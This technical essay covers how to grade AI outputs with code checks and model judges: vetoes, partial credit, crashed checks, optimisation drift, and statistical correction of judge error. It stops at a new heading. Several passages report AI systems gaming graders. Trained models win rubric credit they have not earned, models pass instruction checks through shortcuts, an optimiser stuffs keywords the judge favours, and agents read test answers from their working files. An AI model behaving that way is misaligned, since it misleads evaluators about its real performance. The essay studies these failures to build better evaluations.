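### The case for partial credit

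Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. This agent is much better than one that fails immediately, but a check that vetoes any attempt without a completed refund would give both zero, so a developer comparing two versions of the agent would not see the improvement.

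Zeros can also hold back training. In a common method that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model produces several answers to the same question and learns from the differences between their rewards. If every answer gets zero, the model learns nothing from that question. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no check offers only two levels of reward, while a rubric can reward progress on each criterion.

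Partial credit is compatible with Anthropic's advice to use deterministic graders "where possible", because that advice concerns how to grade each criterion and leaves open how to add up the results. For example, code can give one point for verifying the customer and another for processing the refund.

It is therefore sensible to veto forbidden actions but give partial credit for unfinished work. An employee can complete a missing refund, but a kind explanation does not undo an unauthorised payment of $140. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models to describe images faithfully, makes this distinction by giving answers partial credit for the positive criteria they meet and cancelling that credit if a violation of a "pitfall" criterion is confirmed.

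Other designs limit the veto in different ways. *RUBAS* applies its penalty only to the part of the rubric containing the violated criterion. Yu and colleagues separate essential criteria from additional ones:

score = content mask × format mask × weighted sum

The content mask is 0 if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and 1 otherwise. The format mask is 0 for faults such as endless repetition. *Hybrid Reinforcement* uses a model's graded scores to distinguish between answers but ties those scores to the code's result.

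An evaluator can also keep both a gated verdict for deciding whether to send the reply and an ungated score for tracking progress. The ungated score requires calling the judge even on replies that the check rejects.

### What a gate changes in 1,000 answers

Suppose 300 of 1,000 refund replies are bad. The check rejects 150 of them, along with 7 good replies. Without the check, the judge passes 20% of bad replies and fails 10% of good ones, so it makes 60 false passes and 70 false fails.

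When the check runs first, the judge receives 843 replies, 150 bad and 693 good. If the judge's errors are independent of the check's, it passes 20% of the bad replies, or 30. It also fails about 69 of the good ones. Adding the 7 that the check wrongly failed gives about 76 false fails.

| Grading | False passes | False fails | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 150 | 7 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 60 | 70 | 1,000 |
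| Check first, independent errors | 30 | about 76 | 843 |
| Check first, catching only bad replies the judge would also catch | 60 | about 76 | 843 |
| Check first, catching every bad reply the judge would miss | 0 | about 76 | 843 |

The check rejects 150 bad replies in all three gated cases, but the benefit ranges from nothing to the removal of every false pass, depending on how many of those 150 the judge would have passed. A check mainly saves money when the judge already detects the fault, but it also improves the verdicts when the judge misses the fault, as with a reply of 163 words.

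Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove a general version of this result. If an answer has to pass both graders, adding the second cannot increase false passes or reduce false fails, however poor the second grader is. This is because every bad answer that passes both graders also passes the first, and every good answer that the first rejects remains rejected. A reply that fails the check therefore still fails, even if it contains text designed to manipulate the judge. If passing either grader is enough, a second grader can add false passes and remove false fails, but not the reverse.

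A gate can improve individual verdicts and still make the overall pass rate a worse estimate of the share of replies that are good. In the example, 700 replies are good, and the judge alone passes 690 because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If errors are independent, adding the gate reduces the total number of errors from 130 to about 106, but only about 654 replies pass.

### Does the order matter?

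If a reply must pass both the deterministic check and the judge, and the judge receives the same information either way, the order of the two does not change the final verdict, because a reply that fails either one fails overall.

The order does change the cost. Suppose graders A and B cost c_A and c_B per answer and reject shares r_A and r_B of all answers. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − r_A) × c_B per answer, and running B first costs c_B + (1 − r_B) × c_A. A should therefore go first if

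c_A ÷ r_A < c_B ÷ r_B

In the example, the check rejects 15.7% of the replies and the judge rejects 31%, so the check should go first if it costs less than about half as much to run as the judge. Simple code always costs less than that, but a check that has to run a submitted program for hours may not.

The saving from avoiding judge calls depends on their price and can be tiny. At $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts, the highest price in the test by Lukassen and colleagues, avoiding 157 calls saves about $1.14. Avoiding 157 gradings at $66 per submission, the cost in PaperBench with o3-mini, would save more than $10,000.

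Placing the gate before the judge also changes the mix of replies the judge receives, lowering the share of bad ones from 30% to 18%. Raw agreement depends on this mix, so an evaluator should not compare the judge's raw agreement before and after adding a gate.

If the check runs first, the log has a precise reason for each of the 157 rejected replies, such as "refund of $140 exceeds $100", but no verdict from the judge, so it doesn't show whether the judge would have passed any of them. It is worth running both graders on every reply while testing a new gate.

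### Which checks deserve a veto?

A veto makes sense if breaking the rule makes the answer unacceptable whatever else it contains, and if the check rarely rejects good answers. The assistant's instructions also have to state the rule.

Some widely used checks fail the accuracy condition. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by rules, 38.5% of which were correct. Suppose the refund check still rejected 157 replies, but 60 of them were good. If its errors were independent of the judge's, it would prevent about 19 false passes and add about 54 false fails, whereas the original check prevents 30 and adds about 6.

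A rule that often rejects good answers can still be useful if the answers it accepts are reliably correct, as with the mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested. Such a rule should accept clear matches and leave all other answers to the judge.

Even accurate gates can reject many good answers when there are enough of them. If each of ten gates wrongly rejects 1% of good answers and their errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. For minor rules, a warning may be better. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for writing damage reports on medical devices that uses both gates and warnings. Missing mandatory information stops the system before the language model writes anything, while too many smaller mismatches can produce only a warning. In the refund case, a gate should reject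 a payment above $100, but a reply of 152 words may need only a warning.

### What if a check crashes?

A crashed check has not graded the answer, so the software should not record a pass, a fail or an average score. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 while another model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the program could not read, so it silently entered a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken instructions as the best version.

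Recording a crash as a failure is no safer. In another case, the judged model returned correct results as a list, but the scoring program expected a different structure and crashed. Wahi reports that such a crash could produce a pass rate of 0% and make the system discard a sound change.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: pass, reject and "could not run". The choice between the last two depends on who was responsible for the faulty file. If an agent's own output is empty or unreadable, the check should reject it, because the agent can fix it. If the reference data are unreadable, the check could not run, and another attempt by the agent won't help. For the refund assistant, a reply in the wrong format should be rejected, while an unavailable payment database means the check could not run.

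Before they set this rule, 24 of their checks returned "could not run" for empty or malformed work. As a result, 84 of 233 test cases were left out of the error rates, which made the results look better than they should have. An evaluator should retry the check, then send the case to a person, and report the number of unresolved cases beside the score. In live use, the company should hold the reply until the check works.

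A failure in one check also should not erase the results of the others. Sigloch and Benzmüller run their checks as separate processes, so the system can restart a failed component while the others keep their results.

### What happens to rejected answers?

A system can return a rejected answer to the model with the reason for the rejection. Wahi's system allows three revisions and reruns the checks on each one before the judge reviews it. An exact reason such as "remove 13 words" is easier to act on than a low score. But repeated attempts give bad answers more chances to pass. If a model writes three bad replies and the judge has a 20% chance of passing each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The gate from the example lowers the chance per reply to 10% and the chance over three replies to 27%. Both figures assume that the errors on the three replies are independent.

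Some rejected answers should go to an audit even when the system does not revise them. Otherwise nobody will notice that a gate is rejecting good work. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that sends about 10% of the answers rejected by rules to a small model to estimate how many were correct. That share works when there are many thousands of rejections. In the refund example, it would be about 16 of the 157 rejected replies, and a random sample of that size would miss all 7 wrongly rejected ones almost half the time. With so few rejections, it is better to review them all.

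The judge can reduce this work, but a person should decide which replies to restore. If the judge grades all 157 rejected replies and its errors are independent of the check's, it will pass about 36 of them. Only about 6 of those are good, so restoring all 36 would let through about 30 bad replies and undo the gate's benefit. A person who reads the 36 can find nearly all the good replies without reading the other 121.

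## Does checking first give better results in practice?

A gate helps only if it rejects bad answers that the judge would have passed, so arithmetic cannot show whether checking first improves results. A direct test would grade one set of human-labeled, open-ended answers three ways: with the judge alone, with code alone, and with code as a gate before the judge. Each study below covers only part of this comparison, and some support gates only indirectly.

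The purpose of the grades also matters. If a judge overrates a stock phrase, grading a fixed set of answers once produces a few wrong grades. But if evaluators use the judge to optimise a system, repeatedly changing it and keeping the changes that raise its score, the system drifts towards using that phrase in every answer.

### Grading the same answers in different ways

Two comparisons from earlier sections come close to the direct test. Peng and colleagues tried code, judges and a combination of the two on the same pairs of answers. The combination did best, but neither grader in it had a veto. OpenComputer compared code with a judge on the same 120 tasks but did not combine them.

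In a third comparison, a judge alone did slightly better than rules followed by a judge. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested six models with questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. The grader had to decide whether each answer made an unsupported claim about its subject. In one setup, rules settled the clear cases and passed the ambiguous ones to DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, this setup agreed with the reference labels 92.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, grading every answer without the rules, agreed 94.8% of the time.

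The published counts also reveal how far the errors overlap.

| | Claude alone right | Claude alone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, then judge: right | 255 | 11 |
| Rules, then judge: wrong | 18 | 4 |

The difference of seven answers could easily be due to chance. The small overlap in errors is more interesting, because only 4 errors would remain if a person correctly settled the 29 disagreements.

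The comparison has two serious weaknesses. The reference labels came from another model, Mistral Large 3, so the results don't show how often either method agrees with people. The two setups also used different judges, which makes it impossible to tell how much the rules contributed. The rules could also accept answers as well as reject them, so they were not a gate.

Crayton also found that a grader can have high overall agreement with the reference labels and still distort a comparison between prompts. The setup with rules wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable answers under one prompt and 7 of 21 under another. By its labels on 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. By the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points, which could be chance.

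### How many failures does code catch?

The share of failures that code catches varies widely with the task and with who wrote the checks. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports one of the better results. The researchers wrote checks after inspecting failed runs of an agent, then tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. Checks on totals caught 54% of the failures, and adding coverage checks raised that to 93%. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of 8 hallucinations.

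The checks flagged none of the 64 correct runs, but with so few runs the true rate of false fails could still be about 5%. They caught slightly higher shares, 60% and 96%, on the runs that had inspired them, so an evaluator should test a check on fresh cases. The study compared the checks with a monitor of the agent's behaviour, not with a model judge.

Checks that agents write for their own programs can be much weaker. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), checks by the coding agent Codex missed 52% of the failures in the video game Seaquest, 55% in the game Kangaroo, 64% in a program that adjusts computing capacity and 89% in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. In a fifth setting, the game Craftax, the checks caught all eight failures. Codex wrote better checks once it knew their purpose, so at least some of the missed failures were detectable.

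*From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026), a field study of software-writing agents, found a similar gap in a system that relied on gates. A second, independent agent discovered eight defects in versions that had passed all their automatic tests. Known failures recurred for 5 of the 55 rules that a check enforced and for none of the 49 rules that existed only as written instructions. This is weak evidence against checks, and comparing the two groups can mislead, because the developers had attached checks mainly to the most common kinds of failure.

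The number of answers a gate rejects doesn't measure how many failures it catches. *VerityGate* (Gupta, 2026) presents four gates for explanations of credit-card recommendations. The gates compare the sources, names and numbers listed for each claim with a record, and check whether the claim cites the right type of evidence. Before any repair, they rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

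Three people then reviewed 25 claims to test the first three gates. On the 24 claims with a usable majority verdict, the majority agreed with the code only half the time, for a kappa of 0.02. This was partly because the code required an exact match, so it rejected "2400.0" when the record contained "2400.00". The fourth gate, which produced most of the rejections, did better, with 88% agreement on another 25 claims. But a claim rejected by this gate for citing the wrong type of evidence may still be true. Gupta did not test a model judge as an alternative filter.

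*AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents on faulty data, handles such disagreements by using the code's verdict as the main result and the judge's as a diagnostic aid. Its developers treat both as fallible. This is a sensible design decision, but it isn't evidence that the code is right more often.

### What optimisation does to grading errors

Each worthless edit to the assistant's instructions gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, just as each repeated attempt at a refund reply does. If the judge has a 10% chance of approving each of 19 worthless edits, and its errors are independent, it will approve at least one 86% of the time, and later edits will build on those it approved.

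In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this drift during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a judge's rubric verdicts as the reward. Three stronger judges graded the same answers, but their grades did not affect the training. Every 25 steps, the team counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three stronger judges rejected.

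| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the trained model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A stronger judge largely prevented this decline but could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

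The experiment did not include a code gate, but a simple one, such as code that counts words or looks up a ticket number, would probably have missed most of the judge's errors. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required one.

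In mathematics, Huang and colleagues found that model-based graders were more accurate than rule-based ones when tested on a fixed set of answers, but easier to exploit in training. An evaluator choosing a grader for training therefore cannot rely only on its accuracy in such tests.

Models can also exploit code that checks less than the user wants. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request for a blog title in double angle brackets. A model can pass the check by returning the word "title" in brackets. To detect such tricks, they wrote trap instructions and counted how often a model used a known shortcut. The rate rose as high as 65.7% when scripts alone supplied the reward.

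They then added a judge that asks whether the answer does what the user intended. An answer earns the reward only if it passes this judge and all the other checks. This lowered the rate of shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. Without the judge, a model could still score 90.0% on IFEval, so the shortcuts were not visible in the benchmark score. The trap instructions detect only shortcuts that the researchers had anticipated, and the experiment did not include training on the judge alone. The result is still good evidence that a judge can improve on code, which is the reverse of the usual argument for gates.

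*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that code gave full credit to answers with little content, and that publicly released models trained on such rewards followed more constraints but wrote worse answers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) also found this kind of over-optimisation and suggested adding a reward from a model of human preferences.

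### A field report on deterministic gates

Wahi makes the strongest argument for giving deterministic checks priority, in a September 2026 report that draws on several months of automatic prompt improvement. The work covered ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine involved legal and commercial documents, and in the tenth a judge rated the quality of 54 code repositories.

Four checks run before the judge. They limit the number of edits and the number of added examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still works with the same output format. A rejection by code outranks the judge's approval. If both approve an edit, the system applies it, reruns the test cases and keeps it only if

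pass rate after the edit ≥ pass rate before the edit

Wahi argues for checking first because optimisation exploits errors in grading. In one example, a prompt that had lost its entire rubric won because the program recorded a 3 for every rating it could not read.

In another case, the optimiser made the evaluated model begin its explanations with keywords that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at finding defects. This clearly shows that optimisation can exploit a judge, but it is weaker evidence for the gates, because none of the four checks tests for keyword stuffing. Some agents also obtained perfect scores by finding the answers in their working files. Fixing that requires isolating the test rather than reordering the graders.

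Faulty labels caused similar damage. A data error had marked a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant, so a model that correctly reported the omission lost points. In response, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions. A gate that used the same labels would have approved the deletion.

Wahi's team first tried to fix the judge itself. Over six rounds, they revised its instructions and measured how often its ratings of the code repositories exactly matched the reference scores.

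| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Changing the content of the rubric did not help. In the last round, the team's only change was to have the judge write its rationale before its score instead of after, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

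The change requires almost no extra resources and is worth adopting, but there is little evidence for the size of the gain. The improvement was 5 repositories out of 54, or 3 compared with the original rubric, and each figure comes from a single run. Human experts scored only 15 of the repositories. A model that the team had tuned to match those experts scored the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement with another model.

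Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversions over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation and describes each as a bad change that the gates prevented. Few of these events are evidence for running deterministic checks before the model judge.

| Event | Count | Did a check ahead of the judge stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after an edit | 6 | No. The checks and the judge had approved the edit. |
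| An edit told the model to read files or run commands | 3 | Yes, but the judge might have rejected it too. |
| An edit added too many examples | 2 | Yes, but nobody had told the optimiser about this limit. |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | No. A person found it. |
| A model passed an impossible test case | 1 | No. The result revealed a leaked answer. |

The six reversions are the most valuable events, including one where an approved edit had lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. They support testing a change before keeping it, whichever grader runs first. The test was not always deterministic, because on some suites a model judge decided whether an answer passed.

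Code stopped the remaining five edits before the judge saw them. Two of these broke a limit that conflicted with the optimiser's own instructions. No system ran without the gates for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the five the judge would have approved, or whether they would have done harm.

On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that the optimiser could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 it could not. This is good evidence of real improvement, but it doesn't show that the gates helped, because they let every edit through.

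The report makes a better case that gates save tokens. Running the largest suite took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and judging it took about 15,000. A check that takes little compute and stops a broken edit therefore saves a long test run. It also avoids a judge call, but that saves very few tokens.

### Gating the judge's reward during training

A training failure gives a more detailed reason to let code overrule a judge. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a description that a model uses to call it. A tool is useless if its description names a function that the code does not contain.

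The reward added three parts:

reward = format score + share of test questions answered correctly + 0.5 × judge's score

After five training steps, only 2.6% of attempts failed the format check. Two steps later, 28.6% failed, and the average share of correct answers had dropped from 66% to 33%. The model was writing more helper functions, and its descriptions increasingly named functions that did not exist.

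The team blames a conflict between the graders. The code check gave zero to a tool with a missing function, while the judge's rule only halved the tool's score. If the judge's score after halving was 0.4, the broken tool would still earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The team recommends setting the judge's part of the reward to zero whenever the code check fails, or using the judge only to rank tools that pass.

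This is sound advice for designing a reward, but it may not explain the failure. According to the same account, an attempt that failed the check ended before the judge scored it, in which case it could not have collected the 0.2. The team's other explanation fits better: the judge rewarded working tools with many helper functions, and the model carried this style too far. Gating the judge's reward on the check would not prevent that, because the model learned this habit from tools that had passed the check.

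The researchers diagnosed a single run and did not test the gate separately from their other changes. They also advise telling the judge about every rule that code enforces, using code for any rule it can check exactly, and logging each kind of violation. In this run, the violation rates were low at step 5 and gave no early warning, but at step 6 they showed which rule the model was breaking.

In a separate experiment with the final system, removing the judge's reward altogether lowered accuracy on new types of task from 78.3% to 67.8%.

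*VeriGate* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of gating a reward. It uses a verifier's verdict on the whole answer to gate the rewards for individual steps. The gated version did better than versions that always added the two kinds of reward, at several weights. However, the experiment tested rewards for the steps of a solution, not a judge's rubric verdicts on prose.

### Worthless edits and a genuine one

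*Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) reports a November 2026 trial that compared a deterministic gate with a model judge on the same proposed changes. The trial used small models on a laptop to improve a prompt for condensing text. The deterministic gate was code that scored each condensed text from 0 to 2 by checking whether it retained the required items and rules. The model judge, a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, scored the same kind of output from 0 to 10.

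The researchers planted edits designed to impress a judge without improving the result, such as flattering phrases, words from the grader's vocabulary and attractive formatting. Each of the three runs also included one edit known to help.

| Gate | Worthless edits kept | Helpful edit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0 of 11 | 3 of 3 runs |
| Local model judge | 8 of 11 | 0 of 3 runs |

In the first run, an edit with flattering phrases raised the judge's score by 3.0 points but the code's score by only 0.13. The helpful edit raised the code's score by 1.07 and slightly lowered the judge's.

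The contrast is striking, but the trial was very small and specific. The 11 placements covered only five kinds of worthless edit, the helpful edit was always the same, and all the tests used one artificial task. The judge was far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The researchers also measured the true value of an edit with the same kind of code as the gate, which gave the gate a large advantage.

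This trial tested code as a replacement for the judge, not as a first check before it. Still, the results suggest that Wahi's rule, which requires an edit to pass both the code check and the judge, would have rejected all 11 worthless edits, but also the helpful one in every run, because the judge never approved it. The trial therefore supports using code alone where code can score the whole task, which is why Wang and Kong exclude open-ended writing from their method.

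A gate can also be too strict. In early versions of their system, the gate accepted no edits for 30 rounds, although some had raised the average score. Differences in difficulty between test cases had hidden the improvement. The system began to make progress after the researchers adopted a finer score and compared each case with its own earlier result.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of optimisation with and without a gate. A model revised a judge's rubric over several rounds. Without a gate, the revised rubric graded far worse than the original, whether Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus applied it. With the best gate, every measure stayed within six points of its starting value under all three judges.

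The main test covered only 12 environments, and all three judges came from one company. The gate also did more to preserve the rubric's quality than to improve it. On two further datasets, the gates used human labels to decide which revisions to keep, and the researchers scored the results on separate examples. These gates are closer to Wahi's test after each edit than to a check of length or format, and the quality of the labels limits how well they can work.

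## How can a judge's remaining error be measured and corrected?

Better prompts and gates remove only some of a judge's errors. An evaluator can estimate how many remain by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers, and then correct the overall pass rate. The correction doesn't show which unlabelled answers the judge got wrong, so a company can use it to estimate how good its refund assistant is but not to stop a particular bad reply.

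### Checking the judge against people

The sample should be drawn at random from the answers the judge will grade. A sample of answers the judge rejected contains no false passes, and a sample of unusually hard answers makes the judge look worse than it is. An evaluator who wants results for separate groups can sample from each group, then weight the groups by how common they are when combining the results.

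*SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models respect the rules of research integrity, sampled in this way. It drew 200 responses from each of five prompt styles, out of 21,600 in total. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,000 sampled responses, using the same rubric as the judges. Agreement was lowest on prompts that hid their purpose, both among the people and between people and judges.

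Labelers should know the subject and should not see the judge's verdicts. Nagl cites studies in which seeing an existing grade influenced the grades that graders gave, so if labelers saw the verdicts, their labels would probably overstate the judge's accuracy.

The evaluator should also hold back some of the labels while adjusting the judge's prompt. Suppose the judge is right 85% of the time with each of 20 prompts, and its errors are independent from prompt to prompt. On 100 labelled replies, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 91% on average, by luck. The evaluator can see that this prompt's accuracy is still 85% only by testing it on the labels held back.

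The last step is to count the two kinds of error separately. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen refund replies that were not used to adjust the prompt.

| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 140 good replies | 126 | 14 |
| 60 bad replies | 12 | 48 |

The judge accepts 126 of the 140 good replies (a true-pass rate of 90%) and 12 of the 60 bad ones (a false-pass rate of 20%). The false-pass rate is less certain because it is based on only 60 replies, and its 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 32%.

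Real judges can behave almost like Judge A from the first section, which accepted every reply. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

These rates apply only to one judge, one prompt and one source of answers, so the evaluator has to measure them again when any of the three changes. A company can also update a model without changing its name, so it is worth occasionally rerunning the judge on the old labelled answers.

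### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

Running a judge twice is much cheaper than paying people to label answers, but it measures only whether the judge's verdicts are consistent. Norman and colleagues found a large difference between consistency and agreement with labels in their study of 21 judges from nine providers. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 verdicts on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench.

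Sixteen of the judges graded the same pairs of answers three to five times, in both orders. On MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and chose one position about 62% of the time. The judges ran at the setting that makes a model's output vary least, which helps explain the high repeatability.

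The best judge on one test was often mediocre on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, a test of preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, a test of correctness. All the judges scored close together on MT-Bench, so a small difference in score could move a judge several places. The study used a single prompt template and turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so other setups may produce different rankings.

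Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before using a judge: report kappa as well as raw agreement, swap the order of the answers, run the judge at least three times, test it on at least two kinds of benchmark, and check any highly repeatable judge for position bias. Their limit for position bias is lenient because it would let a judge choose one position almost 60% of the time. Public benchmarks cannot replace labels on the evaluator's own answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders unable to detect the quality being tested still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

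Google gives similar advice in its three-part method for auditing judges, described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). First, teams should check whether a judge's scores for the same output vary between runs, since large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Second, they should compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Third, they should use several judges, and Google suggests having separate judges grade separate criteria and at least two different models grade the same output.

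Of these three parts, only the comparison with experts measures correctness, because judges that agree may share the same error. DeShong and colleagues use agreement between judges only to choose which judges to test for accuracy against the experts.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once the evaluator knows the judge's two rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can correct the pass rate:

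true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

If the judge accepts 69% of the refund replies, the corrected rate is (0.69 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70. The correction is only one percentage point because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They would not cancel for an assistant whose replies are good only 30% of the time. The same judge would accept 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of that assistant's replies, and the formula would correct this to 30%.

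The formula treats the two rates as known, but they come from a small sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add that uncertainty to the margin of error. The variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m_bad + θ² × t(1 − t) ÷ m_good] ÷ (t − f)²

Here p is the observed pass rate among n judged replies, f is the false-pass rate, t is the true-pass rate, and m_bad and m_good are the numbers of bad and good replies that people labelled. If the judge grades 1,000 replies in addition to the 200 labelled ones, the 95% margin is about 7.8 points, so the true rate probably lies between 62% and 78%. An evaluator who treated f and t as exact would report a margin of only 4.1 points.

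In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few pass rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This is a favourable case because the corrected pass rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below that. In their test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

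### Are the labels better spent without the judge?

The evaluator could also ignore the judge and count the good replies among the 200 labelled ones. In the refund example, that gives a margin of 6.4 points, narrower than the formula's 7.8. Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, the formula's margin would fall only to 6.6 points.

Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers, the formula can beat counting only if the judge is right at least about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the formula helps only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the older GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

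The formula does poorly for the same reason as the method that Choi and colleagues tested: it uses the labels only to learn about the judge. Prediction-powered inference also uses them as evidence about the assistant. In its basic form, it takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies and adds the average difference between people and judge on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refined version called PPI++:

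estimate = human rate on labelled replies + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled replies − judge's rate on labelled replies)

Suppose people accept 74% of the labelled sample and the judge accepts 73%, but the judge accepts only 69% of the other 1,000 replies. This suggests that the sample happens to contain unusually many good replies. The basic method, which sets λ to 1, gives 74 + (69 − 73) = 70%. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For this judge it is about 0.57, which gives 74 + 0.57 × (69 − 73) = 71.7%.

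The table shows the margins for the refund example, with the same 200 labels each time.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±7.8 points |
| Counting the labelled replies alone | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic form | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points |

PPI++ is therefore the better default when the labelled replies are a random sample of those being evaluated. The correction formula has an advantage when the labels come from an older batch with a different share of good replies. Lee and colleagues show that it still works then if the judge's error rates have not changed, while basic prediction-powered inference becomes biased.

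### When the judge barely separates good from bad

The correction formula divides by the gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates, so a small gap magnifies every error. With rates of 90% and 20%, an error of one point in the observed rate changes the result by 1.4 points. With rates of 96% and 75%, close to those AICET measured, the same error changes it by almost 5 points. If the two rates are equal, the formula fails because the judge's verdicts don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

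PPI++ is more robust because λ shrinks towards zero as the gap closes. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the human labels, so a useless judge adds little error.

Another approach is to assume that the judge's error rates fall within plausible bounds. Bounds alone give only a range for the share of good replies. If the true-pass rate is between 85% and 95% and the false-pass rate is between 10% and 30%, an observed pass rate of 69% could mean that 60% to 79% of the replies are good.

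*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds on the judge's two error rates with a small set of human labels. Its method finds the share of bad answers and the error rates within those bounds that best fit all the human and judge verdicts. The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but the team normally calculates them from the same human labels and widens them when labels are few. If the judge accepted 2 of 10 bad answers, the bounds on its false-pass rate would be about 12% and 40%. If it accepted 20 of 100, they would be about 16% and 25%.

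The restriction prevents wild estimates but biases the result when the true rate lies outside the bounds, which will happen fairly often because the team uses 75% intervals. In their tests, the method still reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version with separate bounds for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. These reductions in squared error correspond to reductions of only up to about 5% and 16% in the typical error. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

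### Comparing two models

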